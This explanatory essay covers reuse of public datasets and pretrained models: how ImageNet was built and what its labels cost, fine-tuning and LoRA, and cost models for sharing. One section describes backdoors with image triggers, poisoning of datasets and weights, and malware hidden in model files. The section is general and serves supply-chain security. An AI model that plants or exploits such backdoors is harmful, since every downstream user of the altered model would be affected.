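# Public Datasets and Reused Pretrained Models in Machine Learning: Cost, Access and Security

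## What is shared in machine learning and how it is reused

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer who wants a program to recognise a fungus under the microscope collects microscope images, asks experts to mark the ones that contain it, and runs a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers match the experts'. Most developers start with a collection of examples or a trained model that somebody else has published, and add a smaller amount of their own work.

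Reusing pretrained models is common in science. In *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026) searched the journals of four open-access publishers and found 4,656 natural-science papers that used deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. In 1,833 of those papers, the researchers reused an existing model, and in 1,329 they modified it for a new task. These counts are rough because a language model classified the papers. The search terms also included "Pre-Trained Model", which probably raised the share of papers that reused one.

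### From public images to a clinic's classifier

Suppose a small clinic wants software that flags yeast in photographs its staff take by holding a phone to a microscope. Pongpom, Sookkhee and colleagues at Chiang Mai University in Thailand built a model for almost exactly this purpose and describe it in *Fungal recognition in vaginal discharge using deep learning analysis* (2026).

ImageNet is a public database of more than 14 million annotated images. It is a labelled dataset, which is a collection of examples, each with the answer a model should learn to give. In ImageNet, each example is a picture and the answer is the name of what it shows.

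ResNet18 is a neural network whose design Kaiming He and three co-authors published in 2016. The design fixes how many layers the network has and how they connect. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as "mathematical parameters that allow AI models to process inputs and generate outputs". The Chiang Mai team started with weights from earlier training on ImageNet. Training a model on a large general dataset so that it can be adapted later is called pretraining, and the result is a pretrained model.

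The use of the term "pretraining" varies a little. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary and taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ties it to unlabelled data. That fits language models, which learn by predicting a missing part of a text, so the text itself supplies the answer. But the term also covers pretraining on ImageNet, which relies on labels that people wrote.

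The team then modified the network's last layer so that it had two possible outputs, fungus or no fungus, and continued the training on 570 microscope images, with another 143 held back to decide which version to keep. This step is fine-tuning: further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular use. On test images that had played no part in training, the result reached an F1 score of 0.986. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds; a perfect score is 1.)

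Fine-tuning is the usual form of transfer learning, which means using what a model learned on one task to do another task with less data or computing. Some of what a network learns from photographs of everyday objects, such as how to pick out edges and textures, also helps with images as different as those of stained yeast cells. Models pretrained on ImageNet are therefore reused for very different tasks. *Development of approach to an automated acquisition of static street view images* uses ImageNet pretraining to sort pictures of buildings into usable and unusable ones. *Comparing Lightweight Models for Physician-Consensus Pharyngitis Classification* (Miski, Ismail and Makki, 2026) compares five ImageNet-pretrained models on throat photographs of 635 general-practice patients, drawn from a public dataset.

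A fine-tuned model is a file, so before the clinic can use it, someone has to write an application that accepts a photograph, resizes it, passes it to the model and displays the answer. *Explainable ensemble deep learning with semantic searching for skin disease classification* describes such an application for skin lesions. It is a web page built with Flask, a free toolkit for web applications, and a user who uploads a picture of a lesion gets a classification in under half a second. According to the paper, the system needs clinical validation before anyone relies on it in practice. The Chiang Mai team stopped earlier, at a proof of concept, and warns that finding yeast in a sample does not distinguish an infection from harmless colonisation.

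Pongpom and colleagues built a second model, a detector that draws boxes around the fungus, and its history is longer by one link.

| Part | Classifier (fungus present or absent) | Detector (position of the fungus) |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | ImageNet | COCO, a labelled set of pictures of common objects |
| Pretrained model | ResNet18 | YOLOv5s, from the company Ultralytics |
| Intermediate model | none | bestYeast701.pt, a yeast detector available through Hugging Face |
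| Images for fine-tuning and validation | 713 | 609 |
| Software and computing | PyTorch, on Google's Colab service | PyTorch, on Google's Colab service |
| Result | fine-tuned ResNet18 | bestM2.2.pt |

The university contributed local data and expertise. During a laboratory class, 235 medical students took 894 of the team's 1,259 microscope images with their own phones and tablets, and specialists in fungal disease supplied the labels. A clinic that copied the method would likewise add its own photographs and its staff's judgement to what other people had already built.

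### Base models, derivatives and hubs

A pretrained model that others build on is a base model, and any model made from its weights is a derivative. A model can be both, as in the detector, where bestYeast701.pt is a derivative of YOLOv5s and the base of bestM2.2.pt. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, use the terms parent and child models and list the main ways of making a child from a parent. Fine-tuning updates all of the weights or, to save computing, only a small part of them. Quantization stores each weight with less numerical precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Pruning removes weights or whole components that contribute little. Merging combines the weights of several parents, often by averaging them. They also list distillation, which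 trains a small model to reproduce the behaviour of a large one. A distilled model need not contain any of its parent's weights, so it is a derivative only in a looser sense.

The people who compress, fine-tune and repackage well-known models for others are often neither the makers of the base model nor its final users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a growing layer of intermediaries.

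Users mostly find these models on a model hub, a website that stores models and datasets for anyone to download. The largest is Hugging Face, which has over two million models. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Models Become Dependencies* that a developer can load a model from a hub with a single function call, `from_pretrained()`, much as a programmer includes a library of code that others maintain. In the 323 open-source projects they studied, developers then tended to leave the models alone. They added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed ordinary libraries.

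The sequence of data, weights, code and hosts on which a finished system depends is its supply chain. Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, takes over a scheme of eight stages from Lee and colleagues, who drew it up for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like):

1. People create works, such as texts and pictures.
2. Someone turns the works into digital data.
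3. Someone compiles the data into a training dataset.
4. A developer chooses a design, datasets and a training method, and trains a model.
5. The same developer or another one fine-tunes it.
6. Someone deploys the model as a service.
7. Users run it and obtain outputs.
8. A developer adjusts the model further, to improve it or to meet users' needs.

Most of the stages also apply in the clinic, with stained slides in place of creative works. The chain is not always linear, because one developer can pretrain a model on a dataset that another later uses for fine-tuning, and one model's outputs can become training data for another.

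### Forms of publication

Public datasets come as either an index or a snapshot. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls these forms distributed and centralized, respectively.

An index dataset is a list of web addresses from which each user downloads the content. Formally, it is a set of pairs (*url*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ), where *url*ᵢ is the address of an item and *c*ᵢ is its label or caption. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion image addresses with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and maintainers have cost, privacy and copyright reasons not to store such material. The maintainer collected item *i* at time *t*ᵢ, and the user downloads whatever is at the address at a later time *t*ᵢ′.

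A snapshot dataset is a stored copy of content as it was at a given time. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, regularly publish snapshots. Everyone who downloads the same snapshot should receive the same content, and the original websites do not have to serve each researcher separately.

Developers also differ in what they release with a model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer discloses the training data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that developers often present a model as open when they have shared only the weights. The Open Source Initiative's stricter standard, *The Open Source AI Definition*, requires open-source weights to come with the code that produced them and information about the training data, but not the data themselves. In Yann Dietrich's summary, quoted by InfoQ (2024), this information must be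 detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A user may therefore get weights alone, weights with code and a description of the data, or weights with code and the full data.

Sharing weights without training data has become more common. Longpre and colleagues traced downloads from Hugging Face and found that the share going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A developer who discovers a fault in released weights can publish a corrected version, but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

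### What an attacker may alter

Poisoning means adding or changing training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In an image, the trigger might be a small square of white pixels, an example from Vassilev and colleagues. A fungus classifier with such a backdoor would read ordinary slides correctly but answer "no fungus" whenever the white square was in the picture. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the odd answers would soon raise suspicion.

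Poisoning data is only one way to plant a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between control of training data, model parameters and source code, and the clinic's supply chain is vulnerable to all three.

Altering a public dataset, for example by swapping pictures or labels in a set of yeast images, affects only the models that developers train on it afterwards.

Someone who alters the weights needs no access to the training data. They could download the yeast detector, change its weights and offer the changed copy for download, and anyone who fine-tuned that copy would start from the altered weights. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning, using "poisoning" more broadly than it is used above. Inspecting the original dataset would not reveal the change.

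The remaining target is the code or files that carry the data and weights. A model on a hub is a package that usually holds a configuration file as well as the weights. On Hugging Face, as Ajibode and colleagues explain, the loading software needs this file to build the empty network before it can fill in the weights. An attacker who tampers with the package may want to take over the computer that runs the model rather than change the model's output. The known threats Stalnaker lists include malware that attackers hide inside model weights and that assembles itself when the program starts.

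### The argument in premises

A component is a single point of compromise if deliberately altering it affects every system that depends on it. The argument that public datasets and pretrained models fit this definition is as follows.

1. Large labelled datasets and pretrained models are costly to make and cheap to copy.
2. So their makers share them, and other developers reuse them instead of making their own.
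3. Reuse concentrates on a small number of datasets and models.
4. An attacker can alter one of these at low cost.
5. The alteration survives when developers adapt the component, and it escapes their notice.
6. So a single alteration harms many users together.

The last step of the argument holds only if the same component is widely used, easy to alter and hard to check. A popular model that no outsider can change does not meet this condition, nor does an easily altered model that almost nobody downloads. Premise 4 is not needed for accidental faults, because a labelling error in a popular dataset can reach the same users without an attacker.

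## Why large labelled datasets are built once and given away

The first premise is that large labelled datasets are expensive to make and cheap to copy. ImageNet, the database behind the clinic's classifier, is a good test of this because its makers described how they built it in enough detail for an outsider to estimate what the labels cost.

### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, started the ImageNet project in 2007. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes the method. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, where a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. WordNet has around 80,000 groups of nouns, and the team wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of them, or about 50 million in all.

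To find pictures, they searched for each category's synonyms on several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand results per query, so the team added more queries. For "whippet", they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they used the Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian versions of WordNet to translate the search terms. After removing duplicates, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per category.

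Most of the candidate images were wrong, so somebody had to look at every one. Deng and colleagues put the accuracy of image search at around 10%. Li reported a higher average of 26% for mammals in the slides of a talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, with accuracy ranging from 80% for the bottlenose dolphin to 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

Li first thought of paying undergraduates $10 an hour. Her slides show why this would not work. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each, three people to check every candidate and a speed of two pictures a second, the job takes

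40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds,

or about 19 years. That is the time for one person who never sleeps. Someone who worked 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year would need 83 years.

In the summer of 2008 the team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small paid tasks for strangers to do. Workers saw a definition and a page of candidate pictures, and clicked on the pictures that contained the object. Some workers did not read the definition, which could lead to mistakes because WordNet includes unusual senses of words, such as "keyboard" meaning a rack of hooks for keys. The team therefore added a short quiz on the definition.

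Workers also disagreed with each other, and more often about some categories than others. Deng and colleagues therefore let the number of votes vary. For each category they drew a random sample of candidates and had at least ten people vote on each picture in it. From these votes they estimated the probability that a picture is correct, given how many people have said yes and how many no. For every remaining candidate they collected votes until that probability passed a fixed threshold. Their estimates for two categories were:

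| Votes so far | Probability that the picture shows a cat | Probability that it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |

With a threshold of 0.95, for example, two yes votes would be enough to label a picture as a cat, while a Burmese cat would need more than three. An independent group then checked 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correct on average, though later audits of the labels were less favourable.

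The database grew quickly once the workers had started. According to Li's slides, it had no images in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million in April 2010. The 2009 paper reports 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories as of August 2014.

Li's talk mentions more than 25,000 workers. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a later set of slides, gives the final figure as about 49,000 from 167 countries. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the same number and calls the work "ghost work", a term that the anthropologist Gray and the computer scientist Suri coined for such labour. Accounts of the project usually put the number of candidate images at over 160 million. This fits the other figures, since 14.2 million is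 about 9% of 160 million, close to the 10% accuracy of image search.

### What the labels cost

A later project, *Neglected Free Lunch* (Han, Choe and colleagues, 2023), repeated the labelling of the 1,281,167 training images in ImageNet's best-known subset, which has 1,000 categories, to record where workers click as extra information for training. One vote per image cost $24,000. Workers also voted on three new candidate images for every original, so this paid for about 5.1 million votes at just under half a cent each. Ten votes per image would have cost $240,000, which was beyond the project's budget, although three of the eight authors came from the AI laboratory of Naver, a large Korean internet company.

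At that price, the labels of the whole database would have cost

160 million candidates × 3 votes × $0.0047 ≈ $2.25 million.

This estimate assumes three votes per candidate, the planning figure from Li's slides, which give a range of two to five. It uses a 2023 price, and workers in 2008 probably earned less. It leaves out the researchers' salaries, the searching and the storage. If people instead work for $10 an hour and judge two pictures a second, the same 480 million votes cost about $670,000. Only the order of magnitude is reliable, around a million dollars or a few million.

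More detailed labels cost more. Han and colleagues paid $10,000 to have 82,783 images from COCO, the dataset the clinic's detector depends on, labelled by one worker each. That came to 12 cents an image, because the worker had to search for 80 kinds of object and drop an icon on each kind present. Even so, a single worker found only 61.9% of what was there.

A dataset, unlike a microscope, is what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. If *n* users each build the same dataset at a cost of *F*, the total is *nF*, whereas building it once and giving each user a copy at a cost of *c* totals *F* + *nc*. The next table compares these totals for a hundred users, assuming each copy costs $100 in storage and data transfer.

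| What the workers label | One build | A hundred separate builds | One build and a hundred copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-category training set, ten votes per image | $240,000 | $24 million | $250,000 |
| All candidates, two votes each | $1.5 million | $150 million | $1.51 million |
| All candidates, three votes each | $2.25 million | $225 million | $2.26 million |
| All candidates, five votes each | $3.75 million | $375 million | $3.76 million |

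The cost of copying is negligible. But the apparent saving of over $220 million in the three-vote case is an overestimate, because a hundred laboratories would never have spent $2.25 million each. Most would have made a smaller dataset or worked on another problem. The real benefit of sharing was research that would otherwise not have happened.

The builders could have sold access to the dataset, as others did, even though one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Deng and colleagues note that the Lotus Hill dataset, with 50,000 images in around 200 categories, was available only for purchase. They add that the makers of the ESP game, in which players label pictures, had released just 60,000 of the millions they had. Li and Deng list "free of charge" among the project's goals, so that people would use the data immediately and feel part of a community. Selling access would also have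 been awkward because the team did not own the pictures.

### A common test set

Researchers would want to share some datasets even if labels cost nothing. If two teams test their programs on different pictures, one may score better only because its pictures were easier. Building the datasets by the same method does not solve this. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes how Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet from the published description, using images from the same period, and got a dataset with different statistical properties. Most of the difference came from how they combined several votes into one label. If each team had built its own ImageNet, their scores would therefore not have been fully comparable.

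The ImageNet challenge, which ran yearly from 2010 to 2017, gave teams a common test. As Russakovsky and colleagues describe it, the organisers published training images with labels and test images without them. Teams sent their programs' answers to a server, which scored them. From 2011 on, the organisers did not release the test labels, so nobody could tune a program to them. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the program's five guesses did not include the correct category.

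The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, reached 16.4% with a deep neural network now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million weights, and they trained it on two graphics cards that sold for $500 each. The next-best team had 26.2%. (Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, but that was a second entry, for which the team also trained on other ImageNet images. On the same training data the lead was 9.8 percentage points.)

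Neural networks were then a minority interest in computer vision. Hinton had asked a sceptic, Jitendra Malik, what would change his mind, and Malik pointed him to the ImageNet challenge. The field turned to neural networks within a year of AlexNet's result. The vast majority of entries in 2013 were deep networks, and the best error fell to 11.7% that year and 6.7% in 2014. These figures are directly comparable with AlexNet's because the categories and test images stayed the same from 2012. A ten-point gap on a private collection of photographs would have convinced far fewer people.

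A test set becomes more useful with every team that reports a score on it, whereas training images are worth about as much to a laboratory whether or not others use them. Anyone who builds a new test set, even one with better images, therefore has to persuade other teams to switch. As a result, teams tend to concentrate on a few datasets even where the cost of building new ones gives them no reason to.

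Benchmarks become less useful as models approach a perfect score. By 2021, models were close to "solving" ImageNet, according to the abstract of *ImageNet*, a session at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### What builders gain, and who pays for upkeep

Academics who build datasets are rewarded with citations and influence. Li and Deng's 2017 slides show 4,386 and 2,847 citations on Google Scholar, apparently for the 2009 ImageNet paper and the paper on the ImageNet challenge. The same slides show 13,259 for the AlexNet paper, so the dataset's most successful users received more citations than its makers. The makers also influenced what the field worked on. Paullada and colleagues argue that benchmark datasets have been critical in setting the goals and research agenda of machine learning.

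Li has said that ImageNet won none of the federal grants she applied for. In its 2009 paper, the project planned to reach about 50 million images within two years, but five years later the database held 14.2 million.

Dataset makers have less incentive to improve a dataset after they publish it. They get a paper and years of citations from releasing it, but gain almost nothing from correcting a label. All users benefit from a correction whether or not they contributed, so each has reason to wait for someone else to do the work, a common problem with free, non-rival goods. The history of the ImageNet challenge suggests this happened there. Alex Berg, one of the organisers, recalled that when they tried to retire part of the challenge in 2014, companies including Google and Facebook objected because they liked having a central benchmark. Three years later the organisers ended the series and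 handed the competitions to Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, while the database stayed at Stanford. A thorough review of the database's offensive labels for people began only about a decade after its first release.

This evidence does not show how far upkeep falls short, because the organisers' running costs are not in the record. But it suggests a shortfall, as one would expect, and that matters for security because upkeep includes checking files and answering reports of faults.

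### From images to addresses

Copyright limited what the ImageNet team could give away. According to ImageNet's *News and updates*, the project does not own the pictures and "only compiles an accurate list of web images" for each category. Anyone could have the images' web addresses and small previews, while students and researchers could obtain the full images under certain conditions, according to *ImageNet*, a University of Central Florida page.

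To get ImageNet's images, a researcher has to accept terms that allow only non-commercial research and education. The researcher must also agree to defend Princeton and Stanford against legal claims, including claims over copies of copyrighted pictures. The 1,000-category subset is easier to obtain and, according to ImageNet's *Download* page, is also on Kaggle. ImageNet was partly an index dataset from early on, but its maintainers also kept a copy of the images for researchers who accepted the terms.

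Later web-scale collections such as LAION-5B stopped distributing copies of the images. LAION-5B has five billion images, about 350 times as many as ImageNet. If one copy of ImageNet costs $100 to pass on, one copy of LAION-5B would cost around $35,000, and a hundred copies would cost $3.5 million, more than the three-vote estimate for all of ImageNet's labels. LAION-5B's captions came from the web and needed no paid votes. At this scale, the premise that datasets are cheap to copy no longer holds for whoever hosts the images.

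Publishing a list of image URLs and captions, rather than the images themselves, shifts the cost of downloading to each user and to the websites that host the images. It also shifts the legal risk to the user, who now makes the copy.

Privacy is a further reason to distribute an index of links instead of copies of the images. Paullada and colleagues mention objections to face datasets that included personal photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr without the knowledge of the people in them. Even in the 1,000-category subset of ImageNet, which is hardly about people, 17% of the images contain a face. If someone takes a photograph off the web, people who use the index afterwards can no longer retrieve it, whereas a stored copy of the dataset keeps it until the maintainer removes it.

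But an index that stores only the addresses of pictures is a poor basis for comparing models, because pictures vanish and two teams that download them a year apart do not train on the same data. The contents behind an address can also change, which an attacker could exploit.

### Whether labels are still scarce

The case for sharing ImageNet depended on labels being the expensive part of the dataset, but the main cost of general pretraining is now computing. Language models pretrain on unlabelled text, and models that connect images with words can learn from existing captions.

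Labels remain scarce where they require expertise. The fungus and throat classifiers in the previous section, both from 2026, depended on medical knowledge that untrained workers could not have supplied. Suppose a specialist costs $100 an hour and judges four images a minute. Each judgement then costs about 42 cents, about ninety times the price of a vote on Mechanical Turk.

Three such judgements for each of the Chiang Mai team's 1,259 images would cost roughly $1,600, which a university department can afford. For the 1.28 million training images of the ImageNet challenge, they would cost $1.6 million, excluding the cost of the rejected candidates. Expert labels are therefore affordable mainly because a pretrained model can work with few of them. Test sets still need reliable labels even when the training data have none.

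Companies that develop language models pay programmers, doctors and other professionals to write example answers and grade the models' output. The prices and the data are usually not public, so it is hard to tell how this cost compares with the cost of computing. Such data shows a limit of the second premise, that makers share what is expensive to make and cheap to copy. A university team gains citations when others use its labels, but a company that has paid for expert answers may gain more by keeping them from its competitors.

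## What reusing a pretrained model saves

The Chiang Mai team needed only 570 images to train its fungus classifier because it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The training set of the ImageNet challenge is more than 2,000 times larger. How much money this saves depends on how a user adapts the pretrained model and what the user could achieve without it.

### Why features transfer

A network such as ResNet18 processes a picture in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The quantities a layer computes are called its features. Networks trained on photographs nearly always develop the same features in their first layer, which detect edges and blobs of colour. The last layer has one output per category, so it suits only one task.

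*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measured where a network's features stop being general. The researchers split the 1,000 ImageNet challenge categories at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first one to seven layers of the A network into new networks, kept the copied weights fixed, and trained the remaining layers on B. A network trained only on B got 62.5% of its test images right. The new networks matched this with one or two copied layers, did slightly worse with three, and did clearly worse with four to seven.

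Some of that loss came from separating neighbouring layers that had adjusted to each other. When the team copied and froze layers from the B network itself, whose features already suited the task, accuracy on B still fell if the cut ran through the middle of the network, because the newly trained layers could not recover the fit. Training all the layers removed this loss. Networks that started with layers from A and then had every layer trained on B beat those trained only on B by 1.6% on average.

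Transfer was weaker when A contained man-made objects and B natural ones. But Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* that pretraining on photographs helps even with chest X-rays. They also cut photographs, clip art and sketches into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but keeps the pixel values. For photographs and clip art, the accuracy gain from pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, so the networks had been reusing their shape detectors. Pretraining still sped up learning when they shuffled individual pixels, which they attributed to low-level statistics of the images.

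Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights also end up with similar weights. On clip art, Neyshabur and colleagues measured a distance of 178 between the weights of two such models and 822 between those of two models trained from scratch. The fine-tuned pair had more mistakes in common than the pair trained from scratch.

### What adaptation costs in computing and memory

Adapting a model takes the least computation when every layer is frozen except a new last one. For the clinic's ResNet18, that layer has 1,026 of about 11 million weights. Each image has to pass through the frozen layers only once, because the computer can store the resulting features and train the new layer on them. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) found that fine-tuning the whole network was more accurate in 179 of 192 comparisons. With only 47 to 800 training images,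 though, training just a new last layer did about as well or better.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight and needs memory for much more than the weights themselves. With Adam, a common training algorithm, each weight requires 16 bytes: four for the weight, four for its gradient (which determines the next correction) and eight for two running averages. A model with 3 billion weights therefore needs 48 GB, the figure given in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025). Models with more than 100 billion weights need terabytes, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026).

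Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It freezes each matrix of weights *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *AB*,

where *W* has *h* rows and *d* columns, *A* is *h* × *r*, *B* is *r* × *d*, and the rank *r* is small. Take a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many, and only these need gradients and running averages. By the formula in *LoRAFusion* (2025), memory for the layer falls from 268 MB to 38 MB. That is how individual users can fine-tune LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB. The saving is smaller once one counts the intermediate results that training also keeps in memory. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported a threefold reduction for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

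LoRA reduces computing less than it reduces memory use. Full fine-tuning of a model with *N* weights takes about 6*N* arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word): 2*N* to compute the output, 2*N* to pass the error back through the layers and 2*N* to calculate a correction for every weight. LoRA skips nearly all of the corrections, which saves about a third of the operations.

| Method | What training changes | Memory, 3 billion weights | Operations per token |
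|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer | the last layer | about 6 GB | about 2*N*, once |
| LoRA | small added matrices | about 6 GB (12 GB with 4 bytes per frozen weight) | about 4*N* |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 48 GB | about 6*N* |

Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* also gives a saving of about a third, with LoRA using about 67% of the computing of full fine-tuning per token. But LoRA may need more training steps, which would reduce the saving. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), it used 95% of the computing of full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 85% at rank 64, from a single run of each. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports fewer GPU hours with LoRA for two model families and more for a third, where the best LoRA run took longer to train.

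LoRA usually loses little quality compared with full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives the intuition that updating all of a large model's weights is wasteful because a fine-tuning dataset contains far less information than they can hold.

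### A cost model

The comparison between separate and shared datasets carries over to models. Let *C* be the cost of training a model from scratch and *a* the cost of adapting an existing one. For *n* users, sharing is then cheaper when

*nC* > *C* + *na*, that is, when *n* > *C*/(*C* − *a*).

Suppose *C* is $1,000,000, *a* is $1,000 and *n* is 100. Separate training then costs $100 million and sharing costs $1.1 million. The threshold is 1.001 users, so sharing saves money with as few as two. The threshold stays low unless adaptation costs nearly as much as training. At *a* = 0.9*C*, sharing saves money only with more than ten users.

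The average cost per user under sharing is *C*/*n* + *a*, which is $11,000 here. As *n* grows, each user's share of the pretraining cost approaches zero, and *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) leaves that cost out of its comparisons for this reason. But someone still has to pay *C* at the start, while a user who downloads a free model pays only *a*. The next section covers why anyone would pay *C* for the benefit of others.

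The Chinese company DeepSeek has published figures for both costs. Its technical report on the language model V3 puts the training run at 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Further training turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 for $294,000, according to the company's 2025 paper in *Nature*. At these prices, a hundred users would pay a total of $558 million to train their own base models, or $35 million to share one and each adapt it. The V3 figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so the true *C* is higher.

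Adapting a pretrained model can be cheap. Researchers have used LoRA to improve a small language model's performance on competition mathematics for about $9 of computing. Repeating all the experiments and tests behind that result would cost $798, which is closer to the likely cost of a new project.

### Two tests of ImageNet pretraining

By 2018, starting from ImageNet weights was the standard method in computer vision. Kornblith and colleagues at Google tested whether models with higher ImageNet accuracy were also better starting points. They used 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8%, and 12 other image datasets with 2,040 to 75,750 training images each. They trained each network on each dataset in three separate ways: training only a new last layer, fine-tuning the whole pretrained network, and training the same design from scratch. They then measured the correlation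 between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.99 with a new last layer, 0.96 with fine-tuning and 0.55 from scratch.

The team had retrained all 16 networks with the same settings. When they instead used the weights that developers had published, the correlation for a new last layer was low and not statistically significant. Some developers had used training settings that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point but made the features much worse for other tasks. Someone who wanted to download a model and train only its last layer therefore could not rely on its ImageNet score.

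Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 cases, but sometimes by very little. On a dataset of cars, the best network reached 93.3% with fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch. On aircraft, it reached 89.0% with fine-tuning and 88.8% from scratch. ImageNet contains more car pictures than the car dataset, but it sorts them into ten broad classes, while the car dataset distinguishes 196 makes, models and years. Pretraining still saved time, since fine-tuning came close to its best accuracy after 26 passes through the training images, averaged over the datasets, while training from scratch took 444.

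It is doubtful that the correlation holds outside research benchmarks. The 12 datasets all came from the web, like ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) repeated the fine-tuning with 19 models on six datasets that specialists had collected for practical purposes, such as finding leaf disease or melanoma. Among the better models, an extra percentage point on ImageNet brought a gain of at most 0.05 points on four of the six datasets. So a clinic would have little reason to replace its ResNet18 just because a newer network scores higher on ImageNet.

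He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, asked whether pretraining was necessary at all. At Facebook, they trained a detector to find objects in COCO pictures, once from ImageNet weights and once from random ones, and changed little besides the length of training. After the usual 180,000 steps the pretrained detector was ahead, with an average precision of 40.3 against 36.8 (100 would be perfect). After 540,000 steps the detector trained from scratch had caught up. The team then repeated the comparison with fewer pictures:

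| COCO training images | With ImageNet pretraining | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Longer training can substitute for pretraining with 10,000 training images, but not with 3,500. The number of images is only a rough guide, because PASCAL VOC has 15,000 training images but fewer objects in each, and a detector trained on it from scratch never scored above 77.6, compared with 82.7 for a pretrained one.

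These results require a change to the cost model. A user with enough data can skip the general pretraining and train directly on the task, at a cost of *s*. Training separately then costs *n* users *ns* in total, and sharing is cheaper only when *n* > *C*/(*s* − *a*). If *s* is no larger than *a*, sharing is never cheaper.

The number of pixels processed during training can serve as a proxy for the cost of computing. On the schedules that He and colleagues describe, ImageNet pretraining takes 6.4 trillion pixels, fine-tuning on COCO takes 3.0 trillion, and training from scratch takes 9.1 trillion. A single user who did both the pretraining and the fine-tuning would process 9.4 trillion, slightly more than by training from scratch. For a hundred users, sharing one pretrained model takes about 310 trillion pixels in total, while training separately from scratch takes about 910 trillion. Sharing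 therefore saves two thirds, far less than the 99% in the illustration with *C* = $1,000,000.

The two detectors may perform differently on other images even though their COCO scores are equal. *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation* (2019) repeated the comparison for programs that locate body parts in pictures. With half of the training data, models trained from scratch for longer again caught up with pretrained ones on test images like those in the training set, but they never caught up on images of a different kind. This matters to a clinic that will one day replace its phones or microscope, because the new equipment may produce images unlike those in the training set.

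### When reuse stops paying

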